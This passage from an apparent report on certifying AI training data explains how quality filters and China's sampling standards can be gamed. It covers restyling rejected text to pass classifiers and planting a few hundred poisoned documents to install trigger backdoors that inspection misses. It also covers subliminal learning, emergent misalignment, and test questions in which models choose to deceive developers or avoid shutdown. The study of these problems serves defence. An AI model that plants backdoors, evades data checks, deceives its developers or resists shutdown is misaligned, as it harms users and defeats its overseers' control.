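For certification, the weakness matters most when a supplier has to reach a minimum score. A developer could have a language model rewrite a rejected corpus in more formal prose, then resubmit it with the same errors and gaps. The script behind *KinyaMed* met its minimum number of rows in much the same way. An outsider who wanted particular pages in a training corpus could also write them in a style that the classifier scores highly.

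Quality filters can also distort the evidence for their own usefulness. *Gaperon* (2025) hid 35 documents containing benchmark questions in a large collection and ranked everything with four classifiers. The classifier used for the DataComp-LM corpus ranked the benchmark documents so high that keeping only the top 5% of the collection would make them about 20 times as common in the training data, because the filter would keep them and remove 95% of everything else. A model trained on the filtered text may then do better on the benchmark partly because it has seen more of the questions. *Gaperon*'s own classifier, also among the four, did not noticeably favour benchmark documents.

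A certifier could test for these weaknesses before relying on a score. It could rewrite the style of a sample of rejected pages to see how many then pass, and plant benchmark questions to see whether the filter favours them. The certifier should also measure coverage again after filtering, because a single cutoff can remove more of some subjects than others. FineWeb-Edu, for example, gives science pages some of the highest scores, so it removes a larger share of other subjects. Even after these checks, the certifier would still need a proxy run to measure what the model gains.

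### Scores and harmful behaviour

The experiments above mostly measure average results on exams and similar tests. A dataset that improves those results can still make a model less safe. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained on a larger share of unsafe images produced more unsafe images, but the quality of their output showed no systematic change. A team that judged the datasets by output quality alone would have had no reason to prefer the safer one.

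Direct measures of unsafe content do give some indication of how a model will behave. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that adding a small share of unsafe examples to fine-tuning data made three language models less safe. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe responses to one set of test prompts rose from 62% to 86%.

However, a clean score doesn't guarantee a safe model. In *No Safe Dose*, a model trained only on images that the filter had not flagged still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time, and further fine-tuning raised this to 25.3%. Text datasets can have a similar problem. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safeguards, even though a toxicity filter would have nothing to detect in such examples.

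Training on more toxic text can even lead to a less toxic model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) added text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, to a cleaner corpus. Adding more of this text made the pretrained models more toxic, but once the models were steered away from toxic language, those trained on more 4chan text were less toxic. The paper's explanation is that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it. A limit on toxic text could therefore favour the worse of two corpora if developers later apply such steering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that filtering works better for removing dangerous scientific knowledge than for preventing toxic behaviour.

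Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, come closest to testing whether inspection can predict unwanted behaviour. They fine-tuned models on data that seemed unrelated to a particular animal, place or politician but changed how often the models named it as a favourite. People and language models had already screened the data for any visible connection. The researchers tried to predict the changes with a keyword search and with GPT-4o, and both predicted a rate of 0% in every case.

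They also tried running the training examples through the model before fine-tuning and averaging its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. They then added this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
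| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |

The method predicted the right direction in three of the four cases, but it greatly underestimated the largest change and was completely wrong about New York. Wang and colleagues tried different strengths for the added activations and reported the best result. A team that had not yet fine-tuned its model might not know which strength to use. Every example in these datasets carried the hidden preference, and a few such examples mixed into ordinary data would be harder to find.

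The method also predicted a change in safety. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions that didn't mention safety, the model's rate of unsafe responses rose from 40.75% to 44.85%, while the method had predicted a rise to 52.1%. In the panda and New York tests, the method took roughly a fifth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning, so a team could use it as an early warning before a full training run. A certifier would need the model as well as the dataset to use it, and the result would apply only to that model.

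## What inspecting a sample of a web corpus can show

A regulator without access to a developer's model can still have people read a random sample of the training data. Manufacturers have long used this method, called acceptance sampling, to accept or reject a whole batch after inspecting part of it. China now applies it to generative AI training data. The method measures common defects precisely with little work, but it is nearly useless for finding a few hundred harmful documents among billions. Some data also does harm that a reader cannot see in any single document.

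### China's test for training data

Two Chinese national standards took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), covers generative AI services offered to the public. Its companion, GB/T 45652-2025, *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), covers training data.

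An item of data is defective if it contains "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means any of 29 listed risks. Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values, including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, pornography, and false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. Ordinary factual mistakes do not count towards the limit. The list is partly specific to China, but another country could substitute its own and keep the same arithmetic.

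| Check | Result needed to pass | Where the rule stands |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of each source, before and after collection | At most 5% defective | Main text of GB/T 45654 |
| Manual check of at least 4,000 items | At least 96% free of defects | Reference appendix of GB/T 45654; main text of GB/T 45652 |
| Automated check of at least 10% of the data | At least 98% free of defects | Reference appendix of GB/T 45654; main text of GB/T 45652 |
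| Check of at least 4,000 items for personal information | None without consent or another legal basis | Reference appendix of GB/T 45654 |
| The trained model's answers | At least 90% free of 31 risks | Main text of GB/T 45654 |

The two standards apply the 96% and 98% pass marks differently. The appendix to GB/T 45654 calls for a separate sample of each type of data, such as text or images, while GB/T 45652 calls for one sample from all the training data. Suppose 90% of a corpus's items are images and 10% are texts, and that 1% of the images and 20% of the texts are defective. Only 2.9% of all items are defective, so the corpus would almost certainly pass a combined check even though the text would fail a separate one.

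A source can be a website's domain, a data supplier or an entire open-source dataset. A developer who collects web pages directly must therefore check each website, but one who downloads a ready-made web corpus can check it as a single source. A website full of illegal material would fail if checked individually, but could go unnoticed in a check of the whole corpus if it supplied only a small part of it.

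Neither standard specifies how many items to inspect from each source. If a tenth of a website's pages are defective, twice the limit, the site would pass 39% of the time with a sample of 20 pages and about 6% of the time with a sample of 100. GB/T 45652 also requires every source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. Taken literally, this allows at most 100 sources of text in each language, so a crawl of millions of websites can comply only if many sites count as one source.

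Little is known about how GB/T 45654 is enforced. The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, as the "T" indicates. But according to its introduction, it supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion, which gives developers a reason to follow it. Much of the assessment relies on the developer's own records. For example, an assessor checks the 5% rule by reviewing at least 10% of the developer's records of source checks. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in China.

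### How strict a sample of 4,000 is

Four per cent of 4,000 is 160, so a corpus passes the manual check if inspectors find at most 160 defective items. If a share *p* of the corpus is defective and inspectors make no mistakes, the binomial distribution gives the chance of passing:

P(pass) = Σ C(4000, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to 160

Here *k* is the number of defective items in the sample, and C(4000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 4,000 items are defective.

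| Share of the corpus that is defective | Average number of defects in the sample | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 120 | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 140 | 96% |
| 4.0% | 160 | 52% |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 5.0% | 200 | 0.2% |

Inspecting 4,000 randomly chosen documents almost always distinguishes a corpus with 3% defective documents from one with 5%. The precision is nearly the same for a corpus of a million documents as for one of 10 billion. Reading the sample takes about 67 hours at one document a minute.

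A developer who wants to pass reliably needs a defect rate of 3.5% or less. Meeting the limit for each source is not enough, because a corpus whose sources all had exactly 5% defects would almost never pass unless the developer then filtered out at least a fifth of the defects.

Acceptance sampling is good at detecting when a process has gone wrong. If a software update disabled a filter and the defect rate rose from 1% to 8%, inspectors would find about 320 defects and reject the corpus almost every time. Such a failure can change the model's behaviour, as *No Safe Dose* found for unsafe images.

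The table assumes that inspectors make no mistakes. If they miss one defect in five, a corpus with 5% defects looks like one with 4%, and its chance of passing rises from 0.2% to about 50%. A developer could also keep drawing samples until one passes. With a defect rate of 4.5%, ten independent attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one pass, so an assessor needs to see the results of every sample.

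A corpus of 10 billion documents can also pass with 350 million defective ones, or 3.5%. The check for personal information uses the same sample size but is far stricter, because one violation is enough to fail. If one item in 1,000 contained personal information without a legal basis, the corpus would pass only about 2% of the time. GB/T 45652 is similarly strict about fine-tuning data. Inspectors examine at least 1,000 items or 10% of the filtered set, and the data passes only if they find no known safety risks. By the 3/*p* rule, passing with 1,000 random items gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the set is defective.

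The automated check has almost no sampling error because it covers a tenth of the corpus, which is a billion documents in a corpus of 10 billion. Its accuracy depends on the software. GB/T 45654 requires developers to filter all their training data, for example with keyword lists and classifiers, and the automated check uses the same kinds of tools. If a developer uses the same classifier for both, the filtered corpus will score close to 100% however many defective documents the classifier misses. A different classifier can also give a misleading score. For example, if it detects only half of all defective documents and never flags a good one, a corpus in which 3.9% of documents are defective will score just over 98% and pass.

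### A few hundred documents among billions

Sampling can measure a defect rate of 4%, but some defects may be dangerous at rates millions of times lower. Suppose a corpus of 10 billion documents contains 250 harmful ones. A sample of 4,000 contains on average 4,000 × 250 / 10¹⁰ = 0.0001 of them, so only about one such sample in 10,000 would contain a harmful document. Inspectors would need to read about 120 million documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At one document a minute, that would take 2 million hours, or about a year's work for 1,000 people.

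Finding one tampered document would not make the corpus fail, because the manual check tolerates a defect rate of 4%. A zero-defect rule would not help, because a web corpus also contains ordinary defects. If one document in a million had an ordinary defect, inspectors would find about 120 such documents in the larger sample and reject the corpus whether or not anyone had tampered with it.

The figure of 250 comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker places examples in training data to change the model's behaviour. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Earlier studies of poisoning in pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly,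 Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

The experiment used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size was pretrained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest were also pretrained on some smaller and larger datasets. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each combination was run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 training runs.

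The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents supplied 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not noticeably weaken the attack. A percentage limit therefore gives less protection against this kind of attack as the corpus grows, because it allows more poisoned documents.

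The pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues stopped at 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per document, the corpus of 10 billion documents would have 10 trillion tokens, nearly 40 times as many, and the experiments do not establish that 250 poisoned documents would be enough at that size. But even in the largest training set they tested, which would contain about 260 million documents of the same length, a sample of 4,000 would include at least one of the 250 poisoned documents only about 0.4% of the time.

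Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, which the researchers chose because they could measure it during pretraining. In a second experiment, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to plant a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples were distributed.

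Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. This makes the result more relevant to safety, but because they added the backdoor in fine-tuning, the experiment doesn't show that a harmful backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Software can check far more documents than people can. An automated check of a tenth of the corpus would include about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, and a filter applied to the whole corpus would process all of them. The software would still have to recognise them as harmful. Gibberish, for instance, is not among China's 29 risks, so a classifier built for that list would probably not flag it.

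### Harm that no single document reveals

Inspectors might miss some harmful data even if they read all of it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) describe "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. In their main experiments, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a strong preference for owls, wrote lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on the lists picked up the preference, although an inspector reading them would have seen only numbers and no mention of owls. A teacher could pass on misalignment in the same way, making the student more likely to act against its developers' intentions, for example by giving harmful advice.

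Subliminal learning also works through ordinary language. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points after training on text unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points after training on text that contradicted the preference. A filter for content related to the trait would therefore not be enough.

Most of the evidence for subliminal learning comes from teachers and students built on the same model. Nature Asia, summarising the work by Cloud and colleagues, notes that the traits studied were simple and the mechanism is still unclear. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight of its new fine-tuning tasks, but the strength varied. In a summarising task, a preference for whales spread to the student almost completely, while one for giraffes did not spread at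 all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two studies that found the effect brittle. The risk is probably greatest when developers train a model on text written by a closely related model, and smaller for web pages by many different authors.

Other data contains a visible fault but has unexpected effects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers call emergent misalignment. According to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before the fine-tuning. Some answers recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humanity. An inspector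 who noticed the security flaws would probably expect the model to write insecure code, but not to give violent advice. Insecure code also does not clearly fall under any of China's 29 risks.

A limit on the share of bad examples can help here. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, in tests with 6,000 training examples, misalignment appeared once the share of bad examples reached a level somewhere between 25% and 75%. An inspector who knew to count such examples as defects could detect those shares in a sample of a few dozen. But an internal signal linked to the misaligned behaviour was already active at 5%, when tests of the model's answers found no misalignment, so a limit based only on those answers might be too loose.

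Bad examples also differ in how much harm they do. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each harmful example contributed to emergent misalignment, then retrained models without selected examples. Misalignment became substantially stronger or weaker depending on which examples they removed. A simple harmfulness score also identified influential examples, so an inspector could learn more by rating how harmful each defect is than by counting all defects equally.

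### Harm that depends on the mixture

Examples that are almost harmless alone can be harmful in combination with others. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on poisoned data, with and without similar clean data.

| Behaviour in the presence of the trigger | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
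| Qwen3-8B adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| A small image classifier misreads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the German experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. These lists were the poisoned data, and none of them contained a German word. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German, even after as many training steps as the largest mixture required. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the trained model answered most prompts mentioning Michael in German and all other prompts in English.

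Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data resolves an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, and training mostly associates German with the task. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, so the name becomes the better explanation. In their simplified model, the student shows a fraction *L* of the teacher's trait:

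*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give *L* ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 3%.

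This is a problem for any scheme that approves sources one at a time, as China's 5% rule does. Inspectors could approve the poisoned lists and the clean lists separately without learning what the two do together. A proxy run on the poisoned lists alone would not show the effect either, because the model trained only on those lists never answered in German. The developer would have to do the proxy run on the final mixture and repeat it after adding another dataset, even a harmless one.

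The evidence covers two small language models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and one image classifier. The researchers constructed the poisoned data themselves and did not test pretraining. In the German experiment, at least some of the clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. The German answers became less common when the researchers replaced half of the clean number lists with general instructions, and disappeared when they replaced all of them. It is therefore unclear how often such a combination would arise by accident in a web corpus.

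Adding clean data can also make a model safer, though standard tests may miss misalignment that remains. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes mixing selected benign examples into harmful fine-tuning data to reduce emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign examples. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in standard tests, but it still gave substantially misaligned answers to two of eight questions when its instructions resembled the original coding task.

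These effects can arise without an attacker, but researchers have also deliberately made training data that passed screening and still changed a model's behaviour (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026, *Phantom Transfer*; Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*).

### Controls against sabotage

Supporters of acceptance sampling can reply that it was designed to catch defects that a production process introduces at some rate, such as faulty chips from a worn machine, and not sabotage. A saboteur chooses how many documents to plant and can make each one look ordinary. On this view, the 4,000-item check can miss 250 poisoned documents and still do the job it was designed for.

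The reply is fair as long as developers use other controls and do not present a passed sample as evidence against sabotage. China's standards include some of these controls. GB/T 45654 requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. At least one reviewer must approve every example labelled for safety training, and nobody may both label and review examples in the same task. GB/T 45652 recommends that developers detect poisoned data and repair or remove it, but this part of the assessment is optional.

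Source tracing helps with data that no reader would recognise as harmful. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that developers could track where synthetic data came from and test the model that wrote it for unwanted traits. In the owl experiment, a developer could have asked the teacher model about its favourite animal instead of searching the lists of numbers it wrote. This works only if the developer knows which model wrote the data and can test that model.

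Software can also check every example for its likely effect on a model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts whether training on many examples like a given one would contribute to emergent misalignment. This prediction is closer to what a safety inspector needs to know than whether the example contains prohibited content.

Another approach, data attribution, uses a trained model to estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on three models that had acquired animal preferences from lists of numbers. The best method worked well in some cases. For example, training on only the 10% of tokens with the highest scores had the same effect on one model's preference for dogs as training on all of them. The scores were less useful for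 the same model's preference for elephants, and removing whole examples had almost no effect in most tests of another model.

Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain these differences, so a developer would have to validate the method for each model and behaviour. The developer also has to name the behaviour before calculating the scores, so attribution can help investigate a known problem but is not a general search for sabotage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports better results from a method that identified and prevented the transfer of animal preferences without harming the model's task performance.

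The remaining controls apply to the trained model. Draganov and colleagues recommend adding audits after training and methods that examine a model's internal workings. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, on which auditors can test their methods. The blog also lists a technique for training a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. These methods can find a harmful behaviour even if nobody has found the documents that caused it, but auditors can still miss a behaviour if they never use the right trigger.

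China's standards set no numerical pass mark for how well a developer's method must detect backdoors. An assessor following the appendix to GB/T 45654 confirms that the developer has a detection method and has kept records of using it.

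## How dataset acceptance could work for frontier pretraining

The railway team could list what its camera might see because the system had a single job. People use the same frontier language model to write software, ask about an illness and translate a contract, so its developer has no bounded set of conditions from which to derive a dataset specification. Without a specification, the developer has no standard for judging the dataset's coverage or representativeness.

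A developer can still name particular harms and write a criterion for each. For example, it could require that the corpus contain almost no text that would help someone make a biological weapon. A model trained on a corpus that meets this criterion may still be poor or unsafe, but researchers can test whether removing such text changes what the model knows.

Other parts of the method need substitutes too:

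| What the method assumes | What happens in frontier pretraining | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Examples have labels to check | The model learns by predicting the text itself | Measured error rates for the filters that screen the text |
| The dataset is fixed | Developers change sources and proportions before and during training | A manifest: a versioned list of every file with its hash, source and filters |
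| People or sensors produced the data | Other models wrote much of the text | A record of which model wrote each file, and tests of that model |
| Training ends with this dataset | Later stages change the model's behaviour | The same tests on the model after every stage |

A filter's miss rate is the share of hazardous documents it keeps, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless documents it removes. Its precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous, which is low when the hazard is rare. Suppose one document in 1,000 is hazardous, and a filter has a miss rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of a million documents, it removes 980 hazardous ones and 49,950 harmless ones, so its precision is about 2%.

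### Removing text about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested a filter of this kind. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help an attacker. The filter had three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, extracted technical terms from 15,231 research papers on relevant subjects. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained.
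2. A program searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. It flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main stage of pretraining.
3. In the strict version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In other versions, a small classifier read the flagged documents first, and the researchers kept those it considered harmless.

They then tested the models on biology questions that are safe to publish but related to the threat. One format presented four possible answers together. In the other, the model scored each answer separately, so it could not compare the options for clues. Guessing would score about 25% in both.

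| Filter | Four options shown | Answers scored separately | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

In the second format, the filtered models did little better than guessing. The filters did not clearly lower scores on the general tests, and the most computationally demanding one added only 0.83% to training compute.

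The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining did. The researchers acknowledge that this is not much fine-tuning for a determined attacker, although good text on the subject may be hard to obtain. Filtering did not stop a model from using a relevant passage in its prompt, and none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

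The word list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Its precision was probably lower on the real corpus, because more than a third of the test documents were relevant, a far larger share than on the web. When the researchers added the classifier with a looser cutoff, the filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, which suggests that most of the 8.42% flagged by the word list was harmless.

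If 1% of the 410 million documents were relevant, a 2% miss rate would leave about 82,000 relevant documents in the dataset. The results suggest that a model of this size learned little from whatever remained, but a larger model might learn more from the same documents. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider it unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering.

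Anthropic researchers found a smaller effect when they removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The paper reports this as a 33% relative reduction because it measures accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing.

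Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers found a filter ineffective for gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. They conclude that narrow scientific topics, like toxicity, are harder to filter out than whole fields of science or engineering. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draw similar distinctions, but the second cites *Deep Ignorance* for the point, so it adds little independent evidence.

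Some dangerous abilities may also be so entangled with general knowledge that data filtering cannot remove them without losing something useful. Anthropic raises this problem in describing GRAM, an early method for controlling access to dual-use knowledge, which may have the same limitation. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A long news article may contain only two sentences of medical advice, and removing the whole article wastes the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities.

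A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers compared two ways of handling them. Neither trained the model to predict a marked token, but the first let the model read the token, while the second replaced it with a blank marker. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

At the largest size, the model trained with tokens blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, leaving a model that did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering also slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology.

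Rathi and Radford also measured how classifier errors affect filtering. They randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Starting from an error rate of about 11%, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. As with label errors, a developer could measure this effect for its own hazard and use the results to set a limit on the classifier's error rate.

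A developer with a poor classifier can lower its cutoff to remove more hazardous text. This also removes useful knowledge, although larger models recover some of it from the remaining text. It is uncertain whether the trend continues at frontier scale. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from material it finds with a search tool.

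The choice of filter can also affect later safety training. When the researchers trained models to refuse health questions, the model trained with blanks refused about twice as many as the model trained on unfiltered data and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

### Text about AI in the corpus

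Pretraining text can also influence how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether stories and articles about misbehaving AI make a model more likely to misbehave. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. For two versions, they added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training tokens.

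Each test question described a situation and offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any later training.

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
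|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding examples of good behaviour helped much more, so a developer who only capped text about misbehaving AI would miss the more effective change. The word filter was also crude, flagging 9.3% of the pretraining data. A criterion for this hazard might instead need to set a minimum amount of good examples.

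The difference persisted after the researchers gave all four models the same later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. But the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI now did better than the unfiltered one, reversing their earlier order on the questions with matching documents. A developer who tested only the pretrained models would have rejected the corpus that led to the better model after later training.

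The study is limited because Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, did not use the reinforcement learning common at frontier companies, and tested choices between two written options rather than actions. Good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning, and they lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45–47%.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried another way of adding good examples. They inserted short comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, in which an imagined assistant responded to the text according to a written set of values. In their larger experiment, they trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens.

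On a test of risky choices, adding the comments from the start of pretraining worked 19 percentage points better than adding them only at the end. In a smaller run, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the advantage was only about 4 points, so a proxy run of that size would have given little sign of the larger effect. Tice and colleagues, however, got most of the benefit from documents added late. The two methods differ too much for this comparison to show when developers should add such text.

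The benefit on risky choices also appeared only when the later training data matched the style and values of the inserted comments. Approval of a pretraining corpus would therefore have to specify the later training too, and lapse if the developer changed that training substantially.

### What a weak detector costs

Minder and colleagues chose documents for their comments using an existing safety classifier that scores text from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). They treated scores of 3 or more as harmful, which flagged 4.7% of the documents after removing duplicates. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore samples of the flagged documents.

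Of 975 documents the classifier scored as severe, Claude rated 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign. The false alarms included website registration records, safety data sheets and source code. Claude also gave lower scores to 85% of the documents the classifier scored 3 and 98% of those it scored 4.

These errors mattered little in the experiment because a false alarm only added a comment to a harmless page. If a developer used the same classifier to delete text, most of the deleted pages would be harmless, including safety data sheets that a model should probably learn from. A regulator who counted flagged documents would also greatly overestimate the amount of severe material.

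Minder and colleagues audited only documents scored 3 or higher, so the classifier's miss rate is unknown. Together, the audited samples suggest that the flagged set contains about four severe documents for every 10,000 in the corpus. If four in every 10,000 unflagged documents were also severe, the classifier would have missed half of all the severe material.

By the 3/*p* rule, a developer could rule out that rate with 95% confidence by checking 7,500 random unflagged documents and finding none that were severe. The developer would have to check about 370,000 documents to show that the classifier missed no more than 2% of the severe material. A language model could do most of the reading, but people would still have to measure its errors. Nobody reported checking Claude's scores in this audit against human judgements, so the 2.7% depends on how Claude interprets "severe".

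Attackers make detection even harder. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), many filters for poisoned data detect it well in controlled tests but remove too much benign text to be practical at scale.

### What developers disclose

In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* reported that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it or how well it worked. A year later, Casper and colleagues found that model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, still often omitted the amount of data filtered and the compute spent on filtering. These omissions make it hard to tell why one filter worked and another did not.

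*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus. Its description of this filtering doesn't include the miss rate, the false-alarm rate or how much data was removed. The developers plan to add detection tailored to individual harms later.

Outsiders can compare such a description with the public summary that the EU requires, but neither lets them measure the filter's errors. Questioning the finished model doesn't reliably reveal those errors either, because the model may refuse to output information it learned in training.

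Outsiders can test an open-weight model for missing knowledge more directly by fine-tuning it on relevant text and measuring how quickly its score rises, as *Deep Ignorance* did. A slow rise is evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, but it does not show which documents the developer removed. For a closed model, the developer would have to give evaluators special access.

### Proposals for governing frontier data

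Most early work on data governance dealt with direct harm to people, such as privacy breaches, copyright infringement and discrimination. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes using control over data to monitor and reduce the risks from advanced models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) similarly argues that regulators should assess data and models together instead of assuming that the largest models are the most dangerous.

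*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues for governing the data before the model. Regulators would decide what data developers may collect and train on, and for what purposes. One reason is that a small model trained on sufficiently specialised data can match the results of a much larger one, so a threshold based on the model alone can miss the small model.

Data is hard to control, however, because it is easy to copy and models can generate more. The computing hardware for frontier training is easier to detect, but detecting it shows only that training took place, not which data the developer used. *The Conscience Fallacy* therefore recommends controlling both data and hardware.

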